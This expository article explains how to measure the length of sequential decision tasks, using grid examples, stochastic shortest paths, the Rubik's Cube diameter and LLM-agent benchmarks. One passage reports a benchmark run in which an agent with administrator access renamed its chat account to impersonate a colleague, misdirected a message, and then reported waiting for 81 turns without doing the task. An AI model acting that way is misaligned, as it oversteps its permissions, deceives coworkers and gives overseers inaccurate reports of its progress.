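# Measuring the horizon of sequential decision tasks: goal distance, interaction budget and effective horizon

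## Tasks, policies and the counting of steps

In a sequential decision task, an agent takes one action at a time and observes some of the effects of each action before choosing the next. Examples include steering a robot across a room, booking a flight through a website, and fixing a fault in a large program. Researchers usually call the length of a task its horizon, but the term is ambiguous because length can mean at least three things: the fewest steps that could reach the goal, the most steps the environment allows, and the number of steps a given agent takes. For example, a task that needs at least eight steps may have a limit of twenty, and an inefficient agent may take sixteen.

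Length alone can make a task hard. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on large language models (programs that produce text and can act through it when given the right tools). They compared tasks that share the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions success requires, and found that longer tasks made training unstable.

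### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. A small example is enough to define most of it. An agent starts in one corner of an open five-by-five grid, and the goal is the opposite corner. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right. A move off the edge leaves it where it was but still uses a step.

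The *state* is the complete situation of the environment at one moment. In the grid it is the cell the agent occupies, so there are 25 states. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, which in the grid is one of the four moves. After each action the environment passes to a new state, sometimes by chance, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the grid this probability is always 0 or 1. The *goal* is the state, or set of states, that the agent has to reach. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) ask that tasks given in ordinary language, such as resolving a reported software bug, have both a desired end state and a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it.

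A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. This notation covers policies that choose at random as well as deterministic ones, which put all the probability on one action. Running a policy from the start generates a *trajectory*, the ordered record of everything the agent saw and did. An *episode*, or run, is one attempt, from the start to success, failure or a timeout.

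The agent's *observation* is what it sees after each action, which may not be the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two cases. If the observation reveals the state, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If part of the state stays hidden, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the grid, an agent that reads its own coordinates has full observation. If it can feel only which of the four sides of its cell are walls, the nine inner cells feel identical, as do the three middle cells along each edge. The 25 states then yield only nine different observations, so the agent has to remember its moves to know where it is.

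Language-model agents are nearly always in the second position, so their policies take in the history of the run as well as the latest observation. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) writes that history as h_t = (g, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), which is the goal followed by every observation and action up to the current observation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The observation is the current web page together with the shopping instruction, and the action is text, such as a search query or a click on "buy now". The shop returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. Pages the agent has not opened are part of the state but not the observation, and some of its steps will serve only to find out what is on them.

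### Three lengths under one word

*Goal distance*, written d(s₀, g) or just d, is the minimum number of steps in which any policy can get from the start s₀ to the goal g. If chance is involved, it is the minimum expected number of steps. In the grid, d = 8 because the two corners are four rows and four columns apart, and each move covers at most one row or one column. Seventy different routes achieve this minimum.

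The *interaction budget*, B, is the maximum number of steps that the environment or evaluator allows in one run. In the grid, we set B to 20.

The *effective horizon*, L, is the number of steps that a given policy actually takes in a run.

The task fixes d, the evaluator chooses B, and L depends on the agent and can vary between runs. In a deterministic environment, every successful run satisfies d ≤ L ≤ B. Suppose two agents each get ten runs on the grid. The direct agent reaches the goal in 8 steps in six runs, and in the other four it loops until it reaches the cap of 20 steps. The wandering agent always takes a roundabout path that reaches the goal in 16 steps. L is therefore 8, 16 or 20, although d and B are the same in every run.

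The literature uses "horizon" for all three quantities. In Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, a task's horizon is the number of decisions or actions the task requires, regardless of who attempts it, so it is related to d. In *Long-MDR* (2026), on training agents to research questions using tools, the horizon is B, a cap on tool use that starts small and expands during training to "the full 75-turn horizon". The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, warns against "variable horizon" environments, where L varies because an episode ends when something happens, such as a car reaching a hilltop or a balanced pole falling over, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

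Papers also use the same symbol for different quantities. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses H* for the fewest actions an optimal policy needs. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) uses H* for the budget beyond which further steps bring an agent diminishing returns, which depends on the agent's ability as well as the task. For the wandering agent on the grid, H* would be 8 in the first sense and 16 in the second, because the agent never succeeds with a budget under 16 and gains nothing from a larger one.

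"Effective horizon" also has another meaning. In reinforcement learning theory, it commonly means 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a factor below 1 that reduces the value of a reward with each step of delay. Chen, Chi and colleagues use it this way. "Discount horizon" is a safer name for this quantity because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter and does not count the steps taken.

Confusing these lengths leads to wrong conclusions about agents. Wang, Bai and colleagues imagine an agent that spends fifty actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. Anyone who takes fifty as the length of the task will credit the agent with long-horizon work, when it was repeatedly failing at a short-horizon task. A high step limit is misleading in a similar way, because a benchmark that allows 200 steps may contain no task that needs more than ten.

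### What counts as one step

A *step* is one action sent to the environment together with the response to it. The grid has clear boundaries between actions. They are much less clear for software agents, where the number of steps in the same run can change a hundredfold depending on what counts as one action.

The smallest unit that can count as a step is the token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each pass. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts treating every token as a time step with treating every complete response as one. A 400-token answer to a single question takes 400 steps under the first approach and one under the second. *SeeUPO* calls such a one-step task a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation and chooses once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise assigns single responses a horizon of 1 and reserves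 longer horizons for agents that act repeatedly.

Interaction is better measured in complete actions than in tokens. As *CAPO* (2026) points out, the environment advances once per complete action and doesn't change while the model is writing. Token counts track computation, which is why *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) calls their sum the "effective action horizon".

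The next unit above the token is the turn, which is one complete output from the agent followed by feedback. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) indexes trajectories by turn and treats each turn as a string of tokens. A turn can contain a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, and a single tool call can trigger many primitive moves, the smallest actions the environment accepts. If an agent on the grid sends a script that reads "right four times, then down four times", it has made one tool call and eight primitive moves. A decision that carries out several primitive moves is a *macro action*.

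Step counts also depend on the choice of unit in real benchmarks. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on puzzle games that they had to play through the screen, with clicks, drags and key presses. In one setting the agents could also write code, so an agent could copy the board into a program, search for a solution offline and replay all of it in a single call. Play within the games can also be counted in different units. A human player made 1,106 pointer presses on one hard level of a nut-and-bolt puzzle, while for a maze-painting game the benchmark gives the length of the best solutions in slides, with an average of 8.8 per easy level and 21.7 per hard one. Both units are reasonable for their purpose, but a ratio of presses to slides would be meaningless, so L and d can only be compared when they are in the same unit.

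Evaluators also disagree about which actions should count. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, limits the number of interactions with the environment but does not count checking the current state, taking notes or running Python code. An agent can therefore make a hundred of these uncounted tool calls between two experiments without using any of its budget, though they could exhaust it if every tool call counted.

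*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run that shows how far the counts can diverge. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had not copied the repository and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

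That run took 22 minutes. Its log contains 201 events, 98 of which are actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The run's length is therefore 201, 98 or 2, depending on which events we count. Someone paying for the computation will care about the tokens and the minutes. The number of actions is the right measure to compare with goal distance. Anyone who has to repair the damage needs to know about the two outside changes, which a count of all 98 actions does not separate from the rest.

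Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task, and other benchmarks support this. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, limits runs by working time, up to eight hours.

### Task length, context length and memory

Chen, Wang and Qu separate three properties that people tend to conflate when discussing language-model agents. Horizon is the number of decisions a task requires. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

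The number of steps, the context length and long-term memory can vary independently. A question about a thousand-page contract needs a long context but takes one step to answer. A task of several hundred steps can fit in a short context if the surrounding software keeps summarising what has happened, though the summaries may omit something that matters. A model with a huge context window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. An assistant that stores a user's preferences has long-term memory even if each of its tasks takes two steps.

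The *harness* is the software that runs the agent's loop, executes the model's tool calls and selects which parts of the history the model sees. This makes failures harder to interpret. If an agent fails at step 300, the cause may be that 300 decisions gave it too many chances to err, or that the harness discarded the original instructions at step 200. A better harness could fix the second problem without changing d. A session is a continuous period of contact between a user and an agent, and it may contain several episodes or only part of one. L is counted over the whole episode, even if the episode spans several sessions.

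A task's length is also distinct from how much its steps depend on one another. Zhang, Lu and colleagues observe that many computer tasks take a long series of steps, each of which the agent can check immediately. In some of their puzzles, a legal move that looks like progress can make the board unsolvable, and this becomes apparent only several moves later. In one such game, a human player also ran into a proven dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at its levels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore tie a puzzle's horizon to how long a move constrains later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues similarly call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions.

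On either view, filling in fifty unrelated boxes on a form is not a long-horizon task. This is a sensible way to describe difficulty, but a step count cannot capture it, because the goal distance is the same for fifty boxes as for fifty interlocking puzzle moves. Goal distance has the advantage that it does not depend on who attempts the task.

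## Goal distance: the fewest steps that reach the goal

A deterministic task can be drawn as a graph in which each state is a point and an arrow leads from one state to another if a single action makes that change. A plan is a path along the arrows, and the goal distance d(s₀, g) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from the start to the goal. If several states count as the goal, d is the distance to the nearest one. If no path exists, d is infinite.

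### Computing the distance on a grid

Breadth-first search finds a shortest path by working outwards from the start in layers. Layer 0 contains only the start, and each later layer contains the new states that one action can reach from the layer before it. The search stops when it reaches the goal, and the number of the goal's layer is d.

On the five-by-five grid, the layers have these sizes:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
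|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The goal, in the opposite corner, is the only cell in layer 8, so d = 8. No shorter route exists, because any cell that can be reached in k moves appears in layer k or earlier. If the search also records the previous cell when it first reaches each new one, tracing those records back from the goal gives one of the shortest routes.

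With four moves to try in each of 25 cells, the search needs at most 100 checks. If actions have different weights, such as seconds or metres, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight by always extending the route with the lowest total so far.

### Distance when actions can fail

If each move on the grid fails with probability 0.2, leaving the agent in place but still using a step, a route no longer has a fixed length, so the quantity to minimise is the expected number of steps. This is a stochastic shortest path problem, which *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) sets out in general form. At each state the agent chooses among probability distributions over the next state, and it aims to reach the goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. If every distribution puts all its weight on one next state, this reduces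 to the ordinary shortest path problem.

With a cost of 1 per step, the expected cost is the expected number of steps. The distances then satisfy the Bellman equation:

d(g, g) = 0, and for every other state s,

d(s, g) = 1 + minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s′, g), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The 1 is the step the agent is about to take. The sum is the expected distance that remains afterwards, and the agent picks the action that makes the sum smallest.

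On the slippery grid, write d_k for the distance from a cell that is k moves from the goal. The best action is to keep moving towards the goal. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent at distance d_k, so

d_k = 1 + 0.8 · d_(k−1) + 0.2 · d_k,

which simplifies to d_k = d_(k−1) + 1.25. Each cell of progress costs 1.25 steps on average, and eight of them cost 10. The goal distance is therefore 10.

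The shortest possible run still takes 8 steps, which happens when no move fails, with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. About 44% of the optimal policy's runs have at most one failure and so finish in fewer than 10 steps. When moves can fail by chance, a single run can therefore take fewer than d steps. The rule that L is at least d holds only for a policy's average over all its runs, so an agent that finishes one run in 8 steps has not thereby outperformed the optimal policy.

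Chance can also change which route is best. Suppose a goal can be reached by a reliable eight-step route or a four-step shortcut on which each move fails with probability 0.6. The shortcut takes 4/0.4 = 10 steps on average, so the reliable route is better and d = 8, even though the shortcut takes only 4 steps when no move fails.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise. Pacing between two cells forever is an improper policy, while always pushing towards the goal on the slippery grid is a proper one, because the probability of failing forever is zero. Their theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some state. The second assumption holds automatically when each step costs 1, since a run that never ends has infinitely many steps.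 *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) makes the same two assumptions for robots.

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, these conditions guarantee that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and that a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts with any guess for the distances, replaces each one with the value of the equation's right-hand side, and repeats. On the slippery grid, a first guess of zero everywhere becomes 1 everywhere except at the goal, and further rounds raise the start's value towards 10.

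The goal can also move. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh first studied the problem as a pursuit problem, in which an agent tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh treated the agent's and the target's positions together as a single state, so the goal became the fixed set of states in which the two positions coincide.

Calculating goal distance when transitions are random requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) points out that an episode ends only when the learner reaches the goal, which might never happen.

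Requiring a proper policy is a serious restriction. Suppose each move on the grid has a 1% chance of breaking the robot for good and otherwise works reliably. The direct route still succeeds about 92% of the time, but no policy succeeds with certainty, so the expected number of steps is infinite under every policy, and so is d. Software tasks often have the same problem, because an agent can delete a file it needs or lock itself out of an account. One remedy is to report the best achievable probability of success together with the average length of the successful runs.

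Another option is to use a distance that stays finite. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025), a study of whether agents trained on near goals can reach far ones, uses the *successor distance*. If τ is the time of arrival and γ the discount factor, this distance equals the smallest value of −log E[γ^τ] that any policy can achieve. A run that never arrives contributes zero to the expectation instead of an infinite number of steps. Dividing the distance by −log γ converts it into steps, which gives 8 on the reliable grid. With the 1% breakages, it gives 16 for γ = 0.99 and about 8.8 for γ = 0.9. Because γ determines how many steps a given risk is worth, an evaluator who uses this distance has to justify the value chosen.

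### Why the way back can be longer

Goal distance behaves like ordinary distance in most respects. It is never negative, and it is zero from a state to itself. It also obeys the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

One way to get from x to z is to go through y, so the fewest steps from x to z cannot exceed the fewest steps from x to y plus the fewest from y to z.

Ordinary distance is also symmetric, but goal distance need not be. If a one-way door joins two neighbouring cells of the grid, going through it takes one step and returning around it takes three. In a software task, deleting a file may take one command, while recreating it may take hundreds or be impossible. A function that has all the properties of a distance except symmetry is a *quasimetric*.

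*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse: every quasimetric on a set of states gives the optimal costs of some Markov decision process. The triangle inequality and the zero distance from a state to itself are therefore the only constraints that every task's distances satisfy. Reinforcement learning papers often state the same facts with the sign reversed. *A space of goals* (2021), for instance, gives the agent a reward of −1 per step, so d is the negative of the best total reward.

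The triangle inequality gives an upper bound on the distance of a task made of parts. If an agent can find an invoice in at most 6 steps and pay it from there in at most 5, the whole task has a distance of at most 11. This reasoning requires the first part to end in exactly the state where the second begins. The shortest route to any page that shows the invoice may end on a page from which payment takes more steps.

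The number of steps a particular policy takes need not obey the triangle inequality. On the grid, an agent might take 4 steps to reach the central cell when told to go there, and another 4 to get from the centre to the far corner, but take 16 when told at the start to go to the far corner. The distance d always obeys the inequality, so a violation is evidence that the policy is inefficient, even when the true distance is unknown.

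### The diameter of a task

Goal distance belongs to one start and one goal. The largest goal distance between any two states of a task is its *diameter*, D. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a measure of how hard an environment is to learn:

D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)],

where T(s′ | π, s) is the time at which policy π, starting in s, first reaches s′. The diameter is 8 on the reliable grid and 10 on the slippery one, in both cases because of the opposite corners.

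D is based on the worst pair because a learning agent has to try actions whose effects it does not know. Such an action can take it to a bad part of the environment, and getting back may take about D steps. Jaksch and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows no faster than D · S · √(A · T), apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps so far.

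A single dead end makes the diameter infinite, because no policy leads out of it. In some puzzle games, for example, a move that looks harmless can make the board unsolvable, yet the goal distance from the starting board is finite and may be small. A task can therefore have a short goal distance even when mistakes can't be undone.

The number of actions, A, limits how many states can be reached in a few steps, and this puts a lower limit on the diameter D. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in the conference version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, state that D is at least log_A S, where S is the number of states. For the grid this gives log₄ 25, or about 2.3, far below the true value of 8, because many sequences of moves lead to the same cell.

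The Rubik's Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, with 18 moves available at each if any twist of a face counts as one move. The crude counting argument shows that its diameter is at least 16, meaning that some position is at least 16 moves from the solved one. By 1980 a more careful count, which left out redundant sequences, had raised this bound to 18, and in 1995 Michael Reid proved that a position known as the superflip needs 20 moves.

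Upper bounds took longer to prove. In 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 moves always suffice. In July 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge lowered the bound to 20. *God's Number is 20* describes how they split the positions into about 2.2 billion sets, used symmetry to reduce these to about 56 million, and solved every position in them within 20 moves. The computation would have taken a good desktop computer about 35 years. Every twist can be undone in one move, so distance on the cube is symmetric. Every position also looks the same after relabelling the pieces, so the greatest distance from the solved position is also the diameter.

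A diameter measures the worst case, which may be rare. According to *God's Number is 20*, about two-thirds of the cube's positions are 18 moves from solved, and only around 490 million, roughly one in 90 billion, need 20.

### Goals that the agent has to find

The distances so far assume an agent that knows where the goal is. Suppose instead that the goal on the grid is in one of the two corners next to the starting corner. Each is 4 steps away, the two are equally likely, and the agent sees the goal only on arrival. An agent that knows the right corner needs 4 steps, which is the *informed* distance. An agent that does not know must try one corner first. Half the time it finds the goal after 4 steps. Otherwise it has to cross to the other corner, 8 steps further on, and finishes after 12. The average is

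½ · 4 + ½ · 12 = 8.

No policy without the information can do better, so 8 is the *uninformed* distance. The symbol d on its own means the informed distance, since d(s₀, g) refers to a particular goal g.

The uninformed distance depends on where the agent can reasonably expect the goal to be. If the goal is in the left corner three times out of four, an agent that tries the left corner first needs 6 steps on average. The distance also depends on how the agent can get information. If it can spend one step asking where the goal is, it should ask and then walk there, which takes 5 steps every time. For a software agent, reading the documentation can serve the same purpose.

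The uninformed distance is again the solution of a stochastic shortest path problem, but the states are now beliefs, the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible situations. Each observation changes the belief. This distance is usually harder to compute because a task can have far more beliefs than states.

The difference has a large effect on measurements of real search. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots that had to find a named kind of object, such as a flower vase, in an unfamiliar home. Earlier work scores such robots by success weighted by path length (SPL). A successful run earns the length of a reference path divided by the length of the robot's own path, up to a maximum of 1, and a failed run earns 0. The reference is usually the shortest path to the object. Liu and colleagues consider that unfair to a robot that has to search, so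 they added a version that uses the path of an exploring expert, which heads for the edges of the explored area until the object comes into view.

On one of their benchmarks, HM3D-OVON with object categories absent from the training goals, their system succeeded in 69.6% of episodes. It scored 36.5 against the shortest path and 50.7 against the expert's path. Dividing these scores by the success rate gives average ratios within successful runs of about 0.52 and 0.73, respectively. Much of the apparent inefficiency therefore came from not knowing where the object was.

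The expert's path is only an estimate of the uninformed distance. The expert explores systematically but ignores clues, such as that towels tend to be in bathrooms, so a better searcher can beat it, and the maximum of 1 then hides the advantage. The expert succeeded in 96.1% of episodes on HM3D-OVON but only 75.8% on a second benchmark, MP3D-OV. When it fails, its path length measures an unsuccessful search, which is a poor reference for a successful one.

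A benchmark whose tasks involve search should measure efficiency against the uninformed distance. Judged by the informed distance, even a perfect searcher looks wasteful, appearing to take twice as many steps as necessary in the two-corner task. The benchmark should also state the probabilities it assumes, since the uninformed distance is undefined without them. It should report the informed distance as well, which needs no such assumptions and which no run can beat in a deterministic environment. A benchmark that can compute only the informed distance should present it as a lower limit, not as the performance to expect from a good agent.

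### How the action set changes the distance

Goal distance depends on which actions the task allows. If one move on the grid can cover up to four cells in a straight line, the agent crosses the row in one move and the column in another. The goal distance falls from 8 to 2, although the cells and the goal are the same.

The Rubik's Cube shows the same effect. Its diameter is 20 if a half turn of a face counts as one move, but 26 if only quarter turns count as single moves and a half turn counts as two. Rokicki and Davidson proved the second figure in 2014, as they report in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*. Hundreds of millions of positions need all 20 moves when half turns count as one, while only one position and its rotations are known to need 26 quarter turns.

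If each macro action bundles at most k primitive moves and the agent can still make single moves, the new distance in a deterministic task lies between d/k and d. Converting between the old and new distances with a fixed factor is risky. Suppose a macro action on the slippery grid tries to move four times in one direction, each attempt fails with probability 0.2, and the agent sees the result only at the end. The edge of the grid stops the agent from overshooting. Dividing the old distance of 10 by four gives 2.5 macro actions, but the Bellman equation gives about 3.2, because the agent often ends up one cell short and needs another macro action to cover it.

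What counts as one step matters for agents that use a browser. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests several ways of controlling web interfaces, and in one of them a single step can contain up to four primitive actions. Comparing step counts from that mode with counts of single clicks makes the agent look more efficient than it is. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives two reference lengths for each of 369 desktop tasks, one counting single actions and the other counting groups of actions that an agent can choose from a single screenshot. Filling in three visible fields and pressing a visible button would be four single actions but one group.

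In robotics, the duration of each step also matters. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses goals 25 primitive steps ahead in several simulated tasks. Those steps take 2.5 seconds in PushT, where the robot pushes a block, but 1.25 seconds in two other environments. Path length is different again, because it leaves out turns. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the robot moves forward 0.25 metres or turns 30 degrees per step, so turning to face the opposite way takes six steps and adds nothing to its path length. A distance in metres can therefore serve as a reference for metres travelled, but it is a poor guide to the number of actions.

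### Estimating a distance that is too hard to compute

Computing d is manageable given a complete list of states and transition probabilities. Guillot and Stauffer (2017) prove that a broad class of stochastic shortest path problems can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of this list. But the list can be very long. A form with 20 yes-or-no boxes has more than a million states, and each further box doubles the number. When a task is instead described by a short set of rules, deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is PSPACE-complete in general. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems efficiently.

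Finding a short solution is often much easier than finding the shortest one. On a desktop computer, the programs behind *God's Number is 20* solved about 3,900 random cube positions per second in 20 moves or fewer. They found shortest solutions for only 0.36 positions per second, more than 10,000 times slower.

An evaluator can report a range instead of an exact goal distance. In a deterministic task, the length of any successful run is an upper bound on the distance d. On the grid, the wandering agent's 16 steps show that d is at most 16, and the direct agent's 8 steps show that it is at most 8. When outcomes are random, a single run does not give a valid upper bound. On the slippery grid, for example, a lucky run could take 8 steps even though the true distance is 10. The valid upper bound is a policy's average number of steps over all its runs, which an evaluator can only estimate from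 a sample.

Lower bounds come from relaxed problems, which are easier versions of the task with some of the rules removed. Suppose we add walls to the grid, and an agent finds a 10-step route to the opposite corner. Even if it could walk through walls, it would need 8 steps, so d is at least 8. It can't be 9, because each successful move changes the row or the column by one, so every shortest route between these corners has an even number of moves. The distance must therefore be 8 or 10, which we can establish without searching the whole grid. The informed distance also comes from a relaxed problem, in which the agent doesn't have to find the goal for itself.

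For software tasks, the requirements can give a lower bound on the goal distance d. If a form has 12 mandatory fields, each action fills one field, and a final click submits the form, then every policy needs at least 13 actions. The number of actions in a working script is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, d is that number.

Task designers can also set the goal distance themselves. The Sudoku tasks in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) need a minimum of 5, 10 or 15 turns. On the tasks with a minimum of 15, an agent trained by the paper's method ended at an average of 15.41 turns. We can tell that it had almost no turns left to save only because the minimum is known.

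If no such structure is available, the distances may be learnable from data. Wang, Torralba and colleagues train a neural network whose outputs always obey the triangle inequality. Training pushes states as far apart as possible without letting the distance across any recorded transition exceed that transition's cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. They tested the method on MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill, using records of a car driven at random. They divided the car's positions and velocities into 160 × 160 bins, which let them compute the true distances for comparison. Of the methods compared, only theirs recovered these distances accurately both for a single goal and for many. The theory assumes a deterministic environment and data that cover it well. The method cannot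 account for a shortcut that does not appear in the records.

Computed references can also contain errors. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) compares an agent's paths on 180 Minecraft navigation tasks with paths from A*, a search algorithm guided by lower bounds on the remaining distance. The search runs on a simplified model of the game, with positions half a block apart and approximate collision rules. Restricting movement to this grid tends to make the reference too long, while a gap wrongly marked as open in the model makes it too short. The agent's path is reconstructed from position samples taken about once a second. Joining the samples with straight lines cuts off corners, which makes the path look shorter than it was. Because of these errors, small differences between the agent's path length and the reference mean little.

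For everyday computer tasks, the usual source for d is an expert demonstration, one of the three sources that Wang, Bai and colleagues accept for their "intrinsic horizon", along with oracle solvers and formal specifications. In a deterministic task, the length of a correct demonstration is an upper bound on d. The bound is exact only if the expert has found the shortest way, and people overlook keyboard shortcuts and commands. If a task needs 5 actions, the expert uses 10 and an agent takes 15, the agent takes 3 times as many steps as necessary, but comparing it with the demonstration gives a ratio of only 1.5.

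Abhyankar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by calling their reference lengths the "minimal humanly-perceived steps". They found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the reference, and the real excess was larger wherever the annotators missed a shorter way. Annotators can also undercount. If they omit a scroll or a confirmation that the interface requires, the reference is lower than d, and no agent can match it. Because annotators know in advance which menu contains the right setting, their count is closer to the informed distance than to the uninformed one.

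Tasks on the live web may lack even a rough reference length. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, divides each agent's score on a task by the number of steps the agent took, rather than comparing that number with the optimal length, which nobody knows. This ratio can rank agents on the same tasks, but it doesn't measure how many steps the best agent wasted.

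## Interaction budget: the cap on steps and its effect on success rates

A test needs a cap on steps, called the interaction budget B, because an agent stuck in a loop would otherwise run forever. Evaluators also use budgets to control costs. The size of the budget can affect which of two agents looks better.

### Runs that finish and runs that hit the limit

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates two reasons for a run to stop. *Termination* means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, either the goal or a failure. *Truncation* means that the run was stopped only because it reached the step limit, and could otherwise have continued.

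A truncated run that has not reached the goal is a *censored run*. It shows only that success would have taken more than B steps. On the five-by-five grid with B = 12, the wandering agent, which always needs 16 steps, makes 12 moves without reaching the goal. So does the direct agent when it loops. Both runs are counted as failures, although the wandering agent needed four more steps and the looping agent would never have arrived.

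Censoring is common in tests of language-model agents. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the cap from 50 to 300 steps on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. Many of the failures came from running out of steps rather than from wrong answers.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success at the cutoff. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, compares two rules. One counts a goal as met only if the agent ended the run by a given turn. The other stops every run at that turn, continues the simulation without the agent, and checks whether the goal is met. At turn 10, the second rule gave success rates 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points higher, because agents often kept acting after they had done enough to meet the goal.

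During training, an agent should treat a true ending differently from a cutoff. Many learning algorithms estimate the *value* of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After a true ending, that value is zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that have no natural time limit but that researchers cut into short episodes for convenience. At the cutoff, the learner should use its own estimate of the last state's value. If it uses zero instead, it learns that good states have no value when they fall near the cutoff. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

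### How the steps left change the best action

Sometimes the step limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that the number of steps left is then part of the state and the agent needs to observe it. Their simplest example has a safe place and a trap. Waiting in the safe place gives no reward, jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. With a limit of ten steps, the best plan is to wait nine times and jump on the tenth, but an agent that cannot tell which step it is on does best by never jumping.

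The number of steps left can also change the best action in less artificial tasks. In another of their examples, a car sits behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash, which ends the run, with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and a failed attempt that causes no crash leaves it where it is. With one step left, it should overtake, since 0.8 is higher than 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, whereas overtaking at once, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

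Agents can learn to act differently near the time limit when they observe how much time remains. A hopping robot trained to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This policy suits the 300-step task but would be very poor for a robot that has to keep going.

### When a budget is large enough

In a deterministic task, no policy can succeed if the budget B is smaller than the goal distance d. On the grid, where d = 8, a budget of 7 guarantees failure and a budget of 8 is enough for a perfect agent.

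When actions can fail, d is an expected number of steps, and having B ≥ d guarantees nothing. On the slippery grid, each move fails with probability 0.2 and d = 10. The agent reaches the goal within B steps if at least eight of its first B moves work, so the optimal policy's chance of success is

Σ C(B, i) · 0.8^i · 0.2^(B−i), summed over i from 8 to B,

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from B. This gives:

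| Budget B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the optimal policy | 0% | 17% | 44% | 68% | 84% | 93% | 97% | 99.6% |

With a budget equal to the expected distance d, the best possible agent still fails in about a third of its runs. An evaluator who wants bad luck to cause failure in no more than 5% of runs needs B = 13. The budget must be at least as long as the shortest possible successful run, so an agent can still succeed with a budget of 8 or 9, even though that is below d.

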